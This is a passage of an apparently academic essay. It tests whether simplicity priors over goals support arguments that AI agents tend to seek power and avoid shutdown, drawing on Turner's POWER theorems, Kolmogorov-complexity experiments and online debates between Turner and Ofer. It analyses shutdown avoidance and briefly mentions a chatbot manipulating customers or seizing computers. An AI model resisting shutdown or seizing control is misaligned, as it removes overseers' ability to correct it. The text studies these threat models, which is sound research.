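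The same happens in the candy example if candy comes in three flavours and the agent can get any one of them immediately. There are then three immediate outcomes and two that require waiting, so with equal weights the probability that waiting is optimal drops from 2/3 to 2/5. The orbit theorem does not cover this change, because it alters the number of states and so is not a relabelling. A simplicity prior can be more stable here than a count of outcomes. If a program specifies candy first and then uses a few more bits to specify the flavour, the three flavours share the weight that candy had before. They may not share it in a language that has a separate word for each of the five outcomes.

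### Uncertainty about the encoding

The best reply to these objections is that we may not know which encoding is right. Turner and colleagues defend their counting measure on similar grounds. They argue that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking when their conditions are met, but they add that designers do have prior information, since they usually try to specify a good reward function. If the goals in question are those that are simple in an unknown agent's own representation of the world, an outsider may have no idea which states have short names in it. Treating all encodings alike would then be a fair expression of ignorance.

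This reply holds even without perfect symmetry. In the candy example, let p be the probability that candy has the name with weight 0.6, and suppose it is otherwise equally likely to have either of the other names. Candy's expected weight is then 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p), which exceeds one half only if p is above 3/4. In language B, shutdown has more expected weight than avoidance only if one is more than 92% sure that the off switch has the short name. A machine that gives nearly all the weight to one goal lowers both thresholds, but only to about one half. Someone who only suspects that the encoding singles out shutdown should therefore still expect avoidance to have more of the weight.

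The reply fails for anyone with good reason to think that shutdown has a short name, for example because the machine stores a status flag. It also supports the conclusion more than it supports the simplicity prior. Someone who is equally unsure about all encodings ends up with the averaged prior, which gives simple goals no more weight than their complicated counterparts in the same orbit.

Tarsney, and Gallow in *Instrumental Divergence*, both start from ignorance about goals instead of encodings, so their measures don't use description length. Gallow considers an agent whose desires assign a number to each way the world could be. In Gallow's view, a fair distribution over desires should give each world the same expected value, with probabilities symmetric above and below it. Learning how much the agent values some worlds should also reveal nothing about how much it values the others. Gallow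 justifies these conditions with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence implies nothing about what it wants.

These conditions allow the values of one world to be more spread out than those of another, so some relabellings can change the distribution. Waiting is still optimal at least half the time in the candy example, because candy can be the best outcome only if it beats chocolate, which happens half the time. Gallow also proves that each of n options is best with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1). With three plans, candy is therefore best with a probability of at least 1/4, and waiting is optimal with a probability between 1/2 and 3/4. If all the values follow the same normal distribution, an assumption Gallow adds for some results, the measure becomes symmetric and the probability that waiting is optimal is 2/3.

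A simplicity prior generally breaks Gallow's conditions. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three outcomes have different expected rewards. The rewards of different states are not independent either. In language A, learning that cells (2,0) and (2,1) both have a reward of 1 shows that the goal is row 2, which determines the reward of the other 14 cells. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow said the distribution over desires was the natural place to object, and asked which distribution critics would use instead. A simplicity prior is one possible answer, but it is incomplete without an encoding.

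Tarsney assumes less about the shape of the distribution. It must be symmetric, must not rule out any region of possible utility functions, and must give zero probability to functions that value all outcomes equally, since an agent with such a function has no real goals. Tarsney deliberately does not assume that the values are uniform or independent, and does not claim that actual AI systems have goals that are close to random in this sense.

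These assumptions are too weak to settle some choices, as Tarsney shows with an example involving two kinds of power. There are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid a single outcome should take the first option, which always succeeds, while the second succeeds with a probability of 5/6. An agent that wants one particular outcome should take the second, which raises its chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2. A symmetric distribution can give more weight to either kind of agent, so symmetry does not determine which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

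Even after averaging a simplicity prior over all encodings, the relative weight of "get this outcome" and "avoid this outcome" depends on how briefly the reference machine can express "not". Relabelling the states cannot turn one goal into the other, because the first rewards one state and the second rewards three, so the two goals belong to different orbits.

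## How far ordinary programming languages and small machines agree

Müller's altered machine and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior show how much the choice of reference machine can matter. The machines people use might disagree much less about which goals are simple, so a claim about simple goals could survive a change of language in practice, even though no theorem guarantees it. The lengths of published interpreters put an upper limit on the disagreement, and experiments on very small machines give some idea of its usual size.

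### Interpreters measured in bits

The lambda calculus is a notation for computation in which everything is a function and the only operation is applying one function to another. John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, designed in 2004, writes these functions as bits, so every program has an exact length. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a 232-bit interpreter for the language, written in the language itself. His *Nesting interpreters* (2026) reports that the interpreter was down to 196 bits by January 2026.

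A self-interpreter shows how short an interpreter can be, but it doesn't compare two languages. Tromp's interpreter for BF, the eight-symbol language that Legg and Veness used, takes 829 bits in a byte-based version of binary lambda calculus. The shortest description of any object is therefore at most 829 bits longer in Tromp's language than in BF.

This limit holds only if each BF symbol, including the bracket that marks the end of the program, counts as eight bits, because the interpreter reads whole characters. Three bits are enough to tell the eight symbols apart, and at three bits each, a 100-symbol program takes 300 bits in BF but 800 bits in the interpreter's input. The gap grows with the program's length. A longer interpreter that unpacks the symbols would again keep the gap below a constant.

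Tromp leaves the interpreter for the other direction as an exercise. The 829 bits alone allow the odds to change by a factor of up to about 10^250, whereas the odds in favour of avoiding shutdown on the 16-cell grid were 27 to 1 in language A. Fuller languages can need much longer interpreters. *LambdaLisp* is a Lisp interpreter written as a single lambda-calculus function, and an online commenter gives its length as 163,654 bits. Much of that length presumably supports features that a shorter interpreter could omit, but the total is far above the hundreds of bits Kolmogorov hoped for.

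These limits have to cover every object, and two languages can be much closer on a particular one. Tromp has a 167-bit program for the sequence that marks which whole numbers are prime, and compares it with a 23-character (184-bit) Haskell program that lists the primes. Neither is known to be the shortest possible. The 17-bit difference is still a factor of 131,072 in weight, far more than it takes to reverse odds of 27 to 1. The difference can be larger between a language and a compressor. A run of 65,536 ones takes 55 bits in Tromp's language but 344 bits in gzip, which Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used to estimate complexity.

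Some very small languages don't satisfy the invariance theorem in the form that a simplicity prior needs. Stay's *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* discusses Iota, a language built from a single function. Iota programs must form complete binary trees, and the number of such trees grows slightly more slowly than the number of bit strings. Only about 2^986 of the 2^1001 strings of 1,001 bits are valid programs. Iota therefore needs more and more extra bits to describe long random strings, although the excess grows only logarithmically.

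Stay also excludes ordinary binary lambda calculus, because its programs can rely on a marker at the end of the input. Tromp's current definition for self-delimiting programs replaces the marker with a function that makes any program examining it loop forever. Programs must then determine where their input ends without a marker, as the prior requires.

### Running every small machine

The coding theorem gives another way to compare machines. It implies that a string printed by many programs also has a short program. Researchers can therefore run all the small machines of a given type, count how often each string appears, and treat the frequent strings as simple.

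*On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) ranks short strings by complexity using Turing machines and using cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours. It describes the two rankings as strongly correlated, although some strings change places. Its stated hope was to define complexity for short strings in a way that does not depend on any constant.

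Later experiments used far more machines. In *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, Delahaye and Zenil (2011) ran all 11,019,960,576 two-symbol Turing machines with up to four states and obtained complexity values for every string of up to 8 bits. They could abandon any machine still running after 107 steps, because a machine of this size that runs longer never stops.

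*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* extended the count to five states. There are 22^10 such machines, or about 26.6 trillion. The experimenters used symmetries to avoid running all of them and cut off any machine still running after 500 steps. The computation took 18 days on 25 processors. In a test on 12.3 billion machines with a limit of 5,000 steps, only 50 halted after step 500, so the cutoff probably made little difference. The machines produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits.

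For the 1,832 strings that both the four-state and five-state machines produced, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order. Some strings swapped places, such as 000100 and 101001. The correlation measures how stable one formalism's ranking is as its machines get larger, so it is weak evidence about whether different languages agree. Both experiments used the same rules for tapes and outputs, and every four-state machine is equivalent to a five-state machine that never enters its fifth state.

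*Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) has the same limitation. It reports that the frequency of a string agrees with the number of instructions used by the machines that produce it. This supports the method's internal consistency, but both quantities come from the same Turing machines. The comparison with cellular automata is better evidence of agreement between formalisms.

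Coverage has grown little since 2012. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, a recent application of the method, still gives five states as the practical limit for running every machine. There are about 3,600 times as many machines with six states, and running them all would take the same 25 processors around 177 years, even if no machine had to run for longer.

### Objections to the experiments

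In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) objects that the coding theorem relates frequency to description length only up to a constant, which the papers reporting the experiments mention and then ignore. The proof needs a machine that decodes a complicated code, and Vitányi estimates that describing this machine takes much more than 100 bits. The description lengths in the experiments are below about 20 bits, so the constant could outweigh them. Tromp's measurements make the estimate plausible, since a program used to prove the easier half of another standard theorem, about the joint description length of two objects, adds 657 bits.

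Vitányi also objects that the experiments need a machine that satisfies the invariance theorem, and not every universal machine does. One that accepts only programs written twice in a row, for example, doubles every description length. Vitányi's third objection is that a formula in related work appears to give the i-th Turing machine a weight of 1/i. Such weights add up to infinity, so they can't be probabilities. Vitányi concludes that the method is "only suggestive".

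Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, replies that the method assumes that the constant is small, that the invariance theorem applies and that the rankings are robust, and is meant to test the consequences of these assumptions rather than prove them. According to Zenil, machines that violate the theorem are artificial, and nobody has established whether a natural choice of machine ever does so. Zenil adds that standard compressors, the usual alternative, are ineffective on strings under about 1,000 bits and have constants of their own.

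Zenil also quotes Chaitin, who was impressed that most reasonable formalisms gave consistent results for short strings. Zenil argues that this happens because machines whose rankings converge quickly are much more common than machines designed to fail. Zenil and colleagues also found that algorithmic probability may account for up to 60% of the bias towards simple strings in models of computation weaker than a universal machine.

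This is a reasonable defence of the method as an experiment. The invariance theorem alone would allow ordinary machines to disagree wildly about short strings, and this makes such disagreement less likely. But it does not measure the theorem's constant, and claims about power-seeking depend on ratios of weights, not just on rankings.

Two machines can have a perfect rank correlation across goals and still disagree about whether avoidance outweighs shutdown. Suppose that, on one machine, the goal of being in the off switch's cell takes 2 bits and the goal of being in each of the other 15 cells in the grid takes 5. Among these 16 goals, avoidance outweighs shutdown by 15 to 8. On a machine that doubles every length, as in Vitányi's example, the goals take 4 and 10 bits, and shutdown outweighs avoidance by 64 to 15.

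### Proposals for a natural machine

A more direct approach would be to fix a reference machine and accept another machine only if each has a short interpreter for the other. This rules out Müller's machine for a million coin flips, but Leike and Hutter object that it moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. Someone also has to choose how short the interpreters must be.

The measured interpreters show how hard that second choice is. Based on Tromp's interpreter, the limit must be at least 829 bits to admit BF. But if the reference machine resembles Tromp's language, it can probably imitate a dogmatic machine that favours doing nothing with little more than a 200-bit self-interpreter, so the same limit would probably admit the dogmatic machine too. Few pairs of real languages could meet the limit of less than 5 bits that preserves odds of 27 to 1.

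A very small universal machine has little room for special treatment of particular goals, but preferring the smallest one still requires a reference machine, because size depends on what the language treats as a basic operation. In *Combinator Golf*, which is about finding the shortest self-interpreters, Lynn notes that one can get a one-bit self-interpreter by adding a basic function that decodes and runs programs and giving it a one-bit code. Müller's machine gets its one-bit program for a chosen string in much the same way.

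To prevent this, Lynn suggests admitting only functions no more complex than S, a standard building block of the field. With six such functions, Lynn obtains a self-interpreter of 236 bits, compared with 263 for an earlier design by Tromp. However, both the limit on complexity and the code for the six functions are conventions. Lynn's page includes a program that assigns the shortest codewords to the functions the interpreter uses most.

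The smallest known interpreter also depends on how hard people have looked. Tromp's 232-bit interpreter was 4 bits shorter than Lynn's, and the 2026 version is 40 bits shorter. The improvement did not change any description lengths in Tromp's language, but if a rule picks the language with the shortest known interpreter, the chosen language could change whenever someone finds a shorter one.

A small language can also favour one bit value over the other. Binary lambda calculus represents the bit 0 by a function that takes 7 bits to write and the bit 1 by one that takes 6. If a status flag uses 1 for "off", then "off" takes one bit fewer to write than "on", and if the convention is reversed, "on" is the shorter one. Lynn's six-function interpreter, for example, reverses the usual convention for true and false.

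Averaging over many machines would reduce the influence of any one of them. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) describes the counting method as a kind of "mean complexity" over random Turing machines. However, each small machine in the experiments is a program that runs once on a blank tape, not a language in which one could write every description. So the method averages over programs within one formalism, and the experimenters still have to choose the formalism, the number of states and the rule for reading the output.

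Averaging over universal machines requires a weight for each machine, and Müller's attempt to derive such weights from a random walk failed. Zenil's suggestion that well-behaved machines are much more common than others also has no definite meaning without such weights, because there are infinitely many machines of both kinds.

### Which string stands for shutdown

Even if every reasonable machine gave short strings the same weights, we would still need to know which string describes which goal. Suppose an agent can stay forever in any of seven states, and each bit of a 7-bit string shows whether one of those states has a reward of 1. In the five-state experiment, 1000000 is more frequent than 0100000, which is more frequent than 0010000, and 0001000 is the rarest string with a single 1. Each string is as frequent as its reverse. The goal of being shut down is therefore simplest if the first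 or last bit represents shutdown, and least simple if the middle bit does.

With this kind of list, avoiding shutdown has more weight than shutting down, wherever shutdown appears in the list. For an agent that maximises average reward, only one of the 128 possible lists strictly favours shutdown, the one that rewards nothing else. Another 63 strictly favour avoiding it, including the list that rewards everything except shutdown. The experiment treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, so swapping all the 0s and 1s in a string doesn't change its frequency, and these two lists therefore have exactly the same weight.

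This is a majority for power-seeking under all 5,040 orders of the seven states. It follows because the experimenters built a symmetry between 0 and 1 into their count and because every goal is written as a list of the same length. Languages B and C are not symmetric between "off" and "running", and an encoding with a status flag need not use lists of equal length.

Suppose instead that each string names the one state the agent should reach, and that shutdown has a short status code. In the five-state experiment, the string 1011 is about 7,000 times as frequent as 10111011. If 1011 names the off switch on the 16-cell grid, and the other 15 cells have eight-bit names about as rare as 10111011, shutdown has 99.8% of the weight. The Turing machines and their output frequencies are the same as in the seven-state example, where avoidance had the majority.

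## A state description that records past actions

Relabelling moves rewards among a fixed set of states, but a modeller can also split one state into several by adding a detail to the state description. The online commenter Ofer based an objection to Turner's theory on one such detail, a record of everything the agent has done.

Ofer's example extends one by Rohin Shah, in which a student can go straight to college or take a gap year. Nearly every career requires college, but a gap year keeps a few others open, so for a patient student it has slightly more POWER. Now suppose the student describes every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller counts the blog's text as part of the state. The same careers are open to the student, but two different sequences of actions can no longer lead to the same state, because the blog will differ. The state graph becomes a tree, and if the same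 number of actions is available in every state, every state leads to the same number of next states. Ofer pointed out that with independent, identically distributed rewards, all the states an agent can reach at a given time step in such a tree have the same POWER.

A log has the same effect in the candy example. Suppose the agent has two buttons. At *start*, button 1 takes the candy and button 2 waits. At *wait*, button 1 selects chocolate and button 2 selects the hug. After the candy, neither button does anything, but the log records which one the agent presses. Two presses therefore lead to four end states: candy with the log 11, candy with the log 12, chocolate, and the hug. If the agent stays in its end state forever and the rewards are independent and uniform, waiting is optimal with probability 1/2, down from 2/3. As the discount rate approaches 1, the POWER of the state after taking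 the candy rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which is also the POWER of *wait*. With a log of ten presses, the state after either first choice leads to 512 end states and has a POWER of 512/513.

A log of past actions removes the tendency to avoid shutdown only if it keeps recording after the agent has lost its influence over everything else. Suppose an agent first chooses between shutting down and staying on, then makes ten binary choices that affect only the log. If the log records these choices even after shutdown, each first choice leads to 1,024 end states, and staying on is optimal half the time. If recording stops at shutdown, shutting down leads to one end state and staying on leads to 1,024. Staying on is then optimal with probability 1,024/1,025, so the log makes the tendency to avoid shutdown stronger.

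Turner and Ofer disagreed about which kind of log is realistic. Ofer suggested that a security camera in the robot's room would serve the same purpose if the state included its recordings. Turner replied that a robot can no longer affect a camera once it is destroyed, whereas Ofer's log keeps recording the agent's choices even then. Ofer answered that "dead" could just mean that the robot is shut in a box and cannot affect anything outside, while its choices are still recorded inside.

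### Turner's reply

Turner at first dismissed such logs as "really weird modelling choices", then wrote a fuller answer that also covered a simpler version of the objection. In that version, what looks like one terminal state might be a million states that only seem similar to us. Entering one of them would then be optimal for most reward functions, so the theorems appear to depend on a subjective choice. Turner once accepted this but came to think it was wrong. The people who build an agent choose its observations, such as camera images or game screens, and its actions, such as numbers sent to motors. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, the observation and action encodings and the dynamics of the task determine the MDP.

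Turner's example was the screen that Pac-Man shows when a red ghost kills the player. Saying that this screen is five googolplex states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros) amounts to claiming that the encoding lets a reward function tell that many variants apart. The claim is false, as one can check by inspecting the encoding and the game, without running an agent. Turner accepted that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to make the player die immediately.

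On this reply, the conclusion still depends on the encoding, but the encoding isn't arbitrary. Suppose the candy comes in eight wrappers that differ only in colour. An agent with a colour camera can end up in eight different candy states, while an agent with a black-and-white camera has only one. The two agents can therefore face different MDPs in the same shop, with different actions optimal for most reward functions. Each agent's MDP is a matter of fact, but it depends partly on the choice of camera.

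Another commenter objected that the subjectivity had only moved to the choice of interface. One could model Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by ghost, and surviving indefinitely. Avoiding the ghost would then keep no more options open than dying. The commenter thought that such a coarse model would make the agent incompetent, that an extremely fine one would be unusable, and that the reasonable models in between would mostly lead to the same conclusions. Turner replied that no single architecture has to be the right one, and that a forecast should combine the dynamics of the environment with beliefs about which architectures people will build and which reward functions will go with each. Turner found it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice.

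Turner's answer is convincing for an existing system, because anyone can look up what the system takes as input. But we don't yet know what a future system will take as input, and encodings that include a log of past actions are not unusual. Ofer described a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far, including its own messages. If the text includes messages sent after the customer has closed the browser window, POWER is again the same for every state at a given step. Turner agreed, and accepted that most reward functions would then favour no particular action. Ofer objected that a chatbot rewarded for payments might still gain from manipulating the customer or seizing control of computers. Turner answered that this example concerned one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is about most reward functions. Ofer also imagined a state that lists the position of every atom,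 where physical traces of past actions could serve as the log.

Turner's reply is weaker against Dreamland, the large network of harmless states that Thorstad substitutes for shutdown, because Dreamland adds to the environment rather than redescribing it. If designers built Dreamland and gave the agent an encoding that distinguished its states, it would in fact contain many states.

### Splitting the candy

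The earlier example with three flavours of candy extends to any number k of variants that the agent's encoding can tell apart. A log that records three presses after the candy, but nothing after chocolate or the hug, could produce eight variants. If one of the k + 2 outcomes, chosen uniformly at random, has reward 1 and the rest have 0, waiting is optimal with probability 2/(k + 2), or 1/5 for k = 8.

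Now suppose that only half the weight goes to reward functions of this sort. The other half goes to reward functions that ignore the variant and reward candy of any kind, chocolate or the hug, with equal probability. The probability that waiting is optimal is then

½ × 2/3 + ½ × 2/(k + 2) = 1/3 + 1/(k + 2),

or 0.43 for k = 8. The last column of the table gives four-fifths of the weight to reward functions that ignore the variant.

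| Variants of candy | All weight on named outcomes | Half ignores the variant | Four-fifths ignores the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

Dividing the weight evenly reduces the effect of splitting but does not remove it. Waiting loses its majority once there are more than four variants, and its probability falls towards 1/3 as k grows. Waiting keeps its majority for every k only if reward functions that ignore the variant have at least three-quarters of the weight.

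### How a simplicity prior can restore the answer

Turner suggested that a simplicity prior might supply this weight. Ofer proposed weighting each reward function by the chance of meeting an AI system that pursues it, which would probably also involve a simplicity prior. Ofer found it absurd that a log, a tiny part of the environment, should change what most goals favour.

Turner explained the change by comparing two uniform distributions. Suppose that under a uniform distribution over rewards in the original MDP, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. When this distribution is carried over to the MDP with the log, avoiding shutdown is optimal exactly as often as before, but every reward function in it has a value that doesn't depend on the log. A new uniform distribution over the larger set of states gives such functions essentially no weight, so the tendency disappears. Turner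 still expected the tendency to exist in practice, perhaps as a result of a simplicity prior, because he thought the goals people want to give an agent are highly structured.

Under a simplicity prior, splitting a state into more variants has limited effect, because the goals that refer to a specific variant share a roughly fixed total weight, however many variants there are. The size of the effect depends on how that total compares with the weight of the goals that apply regardless of variant.

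Suppose a language uses *a* bits for the instruction to ignore the variant and *b* bits for the instruction to read it, and then gives equal probability to each outcome it can name. The odds of a goal that ignores the variant against one that reads it are 2^(b − a) to 1. If the instructions are equally long, the two groups of goals get equal weight, as in the third column of the table. If "ignore" is two bits shorter, the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability that waiting is optimal is above one half for every k, as in the last column. If it is two bits longer, that probability falls to 0.29 for k = 8. A difference of a few bits can therefore decide whether waiting is optimal for most goals by weight, and the interpreters between real languages are hundreds of bits long.

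The instruction to ignore past actions is short if the state stores the log of those actions in a separate field, because a program can skip that field. It can be long if the state contains only the log. If a chess state is a picture of the board, a short program can check whether White still has a queen. If the state is the list of moves so far, the program must contain the rules of chess and replay the game. Checking whether White opened with the king's pawn, however, takes only a few symbols. With this encoding, ignoring how the position arose takes as many bits as describing the environment's dynamics, the same kind of term that weakened Turner's bound after its correction.

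The invariance theorem does not limit the effect of adding a log, because it compares the lengths of the same reward function on two machines, whereas adding a log changes which reward functions exist. Each old reward function has a counterpart that ignores the log and is longer by at most *a* bits plus a constant for the connecting code. The new reward functions that depend on the log have no counterparts in the old MDP.

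Turner and Ofer also disagreed about how many of the log-reading goals are simple. Ofer argued that only a very small proportion are. Ten two-way choices can produce 1,024 logs, so a rule that gives each log an arbitrary reward of 0 or 1 takes 1,024 bits to write out. Turner pointed to simple exceptions, such as a reward for any log that begins with a given sequence of actions. If each action is a choice between two buttons, specifying a sequence of ten takes ten bits plus a short instruction. For contrast, Turner challenged Ofer to write a reward function that depends only on Pac-Man's screens and makes it optimal to start by circling the level anticlockwise. Such functions exist but are harder to specify.

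Ofer's proportion is correct, but a few short log-reading goals can outweigh very many long ones. Their effect also depends on what they reward. In the two-button example, a goal of pressing button 1 first favours candy, and a goal of pressing button 2 first favours waiting. If the language treats the buttons alike, goals like these cancel out, and the goals that don't use the log determine which button is favoured.

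### Utilities over action histories

Turner later proved a general result about goals that can refer to past actions. In one example, an agent looks at a grid of black and white pixels for 50 time steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, it dies, meaning that its later actions don't affect what it sees. Its utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, can depend on the final picture, on the whole sequence of pictures, or on the sequence of pictures and actions.

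The table compares flipping the first pixel with flipping the second on the first step for a grid of four pixels. The last column gives the guaranteed share of each orbit for which surviving is at least as good as dying.

| What utility depends on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Share for surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final picture | 1 | 8 | At least 8/9 |
| Sequence of pictures | 1 | 4^49, or about 3 × 10^29 | All but about 1 in 3 × 10^29 |
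| Pictures and actions | 4^49 | 4^49 | At least 1/2 |

(Turner's figure for the first row was 16/17, but exactly 50 single flips can produce only half of the 16 possible pictures.)

In the last row, a dead agent can still press any of the four buttons at each of the remaining 49 steps, and each sequence of presses counts as a different outcome. One can therefore pair every history that follows dying with a history that follows surviving. Swapping the utilities within each pair turns a utility function that strictly favours dying into one that strictly favours surviving, and vice versa, so every orbit contains equal numbers of the two. With utilities drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the optimal behaviour has no predictable pattern, and Turner compared it to random twitching.

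Shah had made the related point that such a utility function can be defined for any policy. It assigns 1 to doing what the policy prescribes after each history and 0 to doing anything else. A robot that constantly twitches then maximises utility perfectly, as does an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with A.

Chess engines illustrate how unequal branching can create a preference for keeping options open. Programmers have tested engines that assign a random value to every position, and those that looked further ahead still consistently beat those that looked less far. A move that leaves more legal moves open leads to more positions, one of which is likely to have an extreme random value. Looking ahead therefore favours moves that keep options open, which is useful in chess. If every position had the same number of continuations, as in a tree with constant branching, the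 highest value would be equally likely to follow any first move, and looking ahead would create no such preference.

A reader asked Turner whether the results would hold under a simplicity prior. For goals over action histories, Turner expected the numbers to change but not the conclusion, because a program that rewards a particular action at a particular time is short whichever action and time it specifies. The four-pixel world has 200 goals of the form "press this button at this step", and specifying one takes about 8 bits. One strictly favours dying, three strictly favour surviving, and 196 are indifferent, since a dead agent can still press the button. One goal favours flipping the second pixel, the same number as favours dying, as Turner's argument suggests.

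Turner expects that a simplicity prior would restore the tendency in practice. The result here is compatible with that expectation only if goals about the pictures have enough weight. Those goals are in the same large class as the goals about button presses, and they favour surviving by a wide margin. If a language needs fewer bits to refer to the pictures alone than to the presses, surviving can regain its majority. Turner's argument about short programs does not establish which of the two descriptions is shorter.

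### The vase's "broken" bit

Ofer and Turner had a similar dispute over a single bit of the state, which records whether a vase is broken. Turner and colleagues describe a robot moving through a room that contains the vase. An earlier version of their paper suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking it, because breaking it leaves fewer options. Ofer objected that most reward functions either don't depend on the vase or favour breaking it. If each pair of states that differ only in whether the vase is broken swap rewards, any function that favours an intact vase becomes one that favours a broken vase. Different functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour an intact vase cannot outnumber those that favour a broken one.

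Turner first called Ofer's claim factually wrong, then saw the point and narrowed the original claim to say that most agents will not break the vase immediately, although they may tend to break it eventually. The word "immediately" accordingly appears in the final version of the paper. Ofer thought the same exchange also refuted the narrower claim. Turner replied that an argument for all discount rates cannot simply map one set of states to another, and they did not reach agreement.

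The exchange supports the narrower claim. Suppose the robot can break the vase now or leave it, cannot repair it, and can move around in the same way in either case. Take a reward function under which breaking the vase now is strictly better, and exchange the rewards as Ofer did. The robot can then earn as much by leaving the vase intact as it could previously earn by breaking it, while breaking it earns at most what never breaking it earned before, which was less. Leaving the vase is therefore strictly better after the exchange, so the reward functions that favour breaking it now cannot outnumber those that favour leaving it.

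Some reward functions favour leaving the vase intact both before and after the exchange. One such function rewards a patient robot for an intact vase while the robot is near the door and for a broken vase once it has reached the far wall. But if the reward depends only on the bit and the robot discounts the future, the division is even, because in each pair one function favours leaving the vase intact and the other favours breaking it at once. Turner and colleagues' definition of "most" allows an even division, so Ofer's count and Turner's narrower claim are both correct.

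A robot that maximises average reward loses nothing by waiting. If rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the end state with the highest reward has a broken vase half the time. Leaving the vase intact for now is always optimal, because the robot can break it later. Breaking it immediately is also optimal, but only in the half of cases where the best end state has a broken vase.

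Turner noted that whether agents eventually break the vase depends on how finely the model divides the final states. Suppose the state records where the pieces land, and the robot can produce any of k broken arrangements. If every final state is equally likely to be the favourite, the favourite is a broken vase with probability k/(k + 1). A simplicity prior can prevent this if the language has a short test for "broken" that covers every arrangement. If the state has a single bit for whether the vase is broken, that test is as short as the test for "intact" in any language that treats 0 and 1 alike, but if the state lists the pieces' positions, the test has to compute whether the pieces still form a vase.

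## A world described in physical quantities

In Ofer's Earth-like model, a state lists the coordinates of every atom. The transitions follow the laws of physics, except that at each step the agent chooses some text, which appears somewhere in the world. A working version would also need the atoms' velocities, because positions alone don't determine what happens next. No variable in such a state records whether the agent is on. A program that rewards shutdown has to compute this from the atoms, so a goal that takes one bit in language B could take hundreds here. Enlarging the environment did not produce a majority for power-seeking as long as shutdown had a short description, but it might not have one in a purely physical encoding.

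### Sums and addresses

A reward that treats all atoms alike can be written as a short program. The program can go through the list and add up the atoms' heights or energies, and its length hardly depends on the length of the list. Singling out one atom takes many more bits. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms, and a number between 1 and 10^50 takes about 166 bits to write, plus a few to mark where it ends. An atom can be picked out with far fewer bits only if it has a simple distinguishing property, such as being the first in the list or the highest above the ground. Likewise, "all the matter north of the equator" is a short description, but an arbitrary square metre of the Earth's surface takes 49 bits to pick out, because there are about 5 × 10^14 of them.

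To check whether the agent is off, a program must specify where the agent is and how to test its state. If the agent runs on a machine bolted to the floor, 49 bits locate the machine, and a crude test might compare its temperature with the room's. Testing whether current flows through one particular junction takes another 80 bits, which is enough to pick out a cube 10 nanometres wide from a cubic metre. If the machine moves around, a fixed location won't work, and the program has to recognise the machine by its structure.

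Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimates for another purpose how many bits it takes to specify a location. He argues that a theory of the universe predicts what an observer will see only if it includes the observer's location, so the length of the location's description should count against the theory. In an extreme example, a tiny program writes out all the whole numbers in binary, one after another. The resulting string contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe, but specifying where that record starts takes about as many bits as the record itself. Ordinary locations take far fewer bits. If all the stars that have ever existed are sorted by creation date, specifying the Sun's place in the list takes about 75 bits. Picking the Earth out of eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person out of 7 billion takes 33.

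Hutter considers these additions to program length tiny, and they are tiny when comparing theories. He roughly guesses that a program simulating known physics would take 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that in its shortest version. When comparing two goals, however, a 33-bit difference changes their relative weight by a factor of 8.6 billion. The 33 bits also exclude the program that recognises people in a physical record, which could be much longer than the index.

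Addresses appear to support the claim that simple goals favour power-seeking. Suppose each goal in a family asks for one particular square metre of the Earth to be cold, and all these goals take the same number of bits. The machine warms its own square metre whenever it runs, so the goal of keeping that square metre cold favours shutdown. If the machine can cool a thousand other places, but only while it is running, a thousand goals favour staying on. The odds in favour of staying on are 1,000 to 1, and they grow with the number of places the machine can cool, as they grew with the size of the grid in language A.

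### Short rewards that leave the agent indifferent

Goals that specify a location may have very little of the total weight, however. The laws of physics conserve total energy in a closed system, and ordinary chemistry conserves the number of atoms. A reward for either quantity has a short description, but the agent earns the same whatever it does. Suppose that such rewards have 90% of the weight and rewards for a particular place being cold have the remaining 10%. Nearly all of that 10% belongs to places that the agent cannot affect. Avoiding shutdown is then strictly optimal for only about 2 × 10^−13 of the weight, and the agent is indifferent to shutdown for almost all of the rest.

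The odds are still 1,000 to 1, but it would be misleading to say most simple goals favour avoiding shutdown. The odds are also fragile, because the goals they compare have so little total weight. If the language had another way to express "the agent is off" in 42 bits, that one goal would outweigh all the goals that favour staying on. A small bonus for something the agent can influence would break the ties, but the bonus must also be described, and its effect depends on what it rewards.

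Some short sums do depend on what the agent does, and they can favour either switching off or staying on. For example, a reward for low total kinetic energy of all atoms amounts to a reward for a colder planet. An agent that can only give off heat serves this goal best by switching off, but one that could build a sunshade in orbit would do better by staying on. The reward program is the same in both cases, so the result depends on the agent's abilities.

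### How physicists choose an encoding

Physicists face a similar choice when they measure the complexity of a physical state. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, build a theory of heat and work on a definition by the computer scientist Péter Gács. The algorithmic entropy of x is

K(x) + log₂ π(x),

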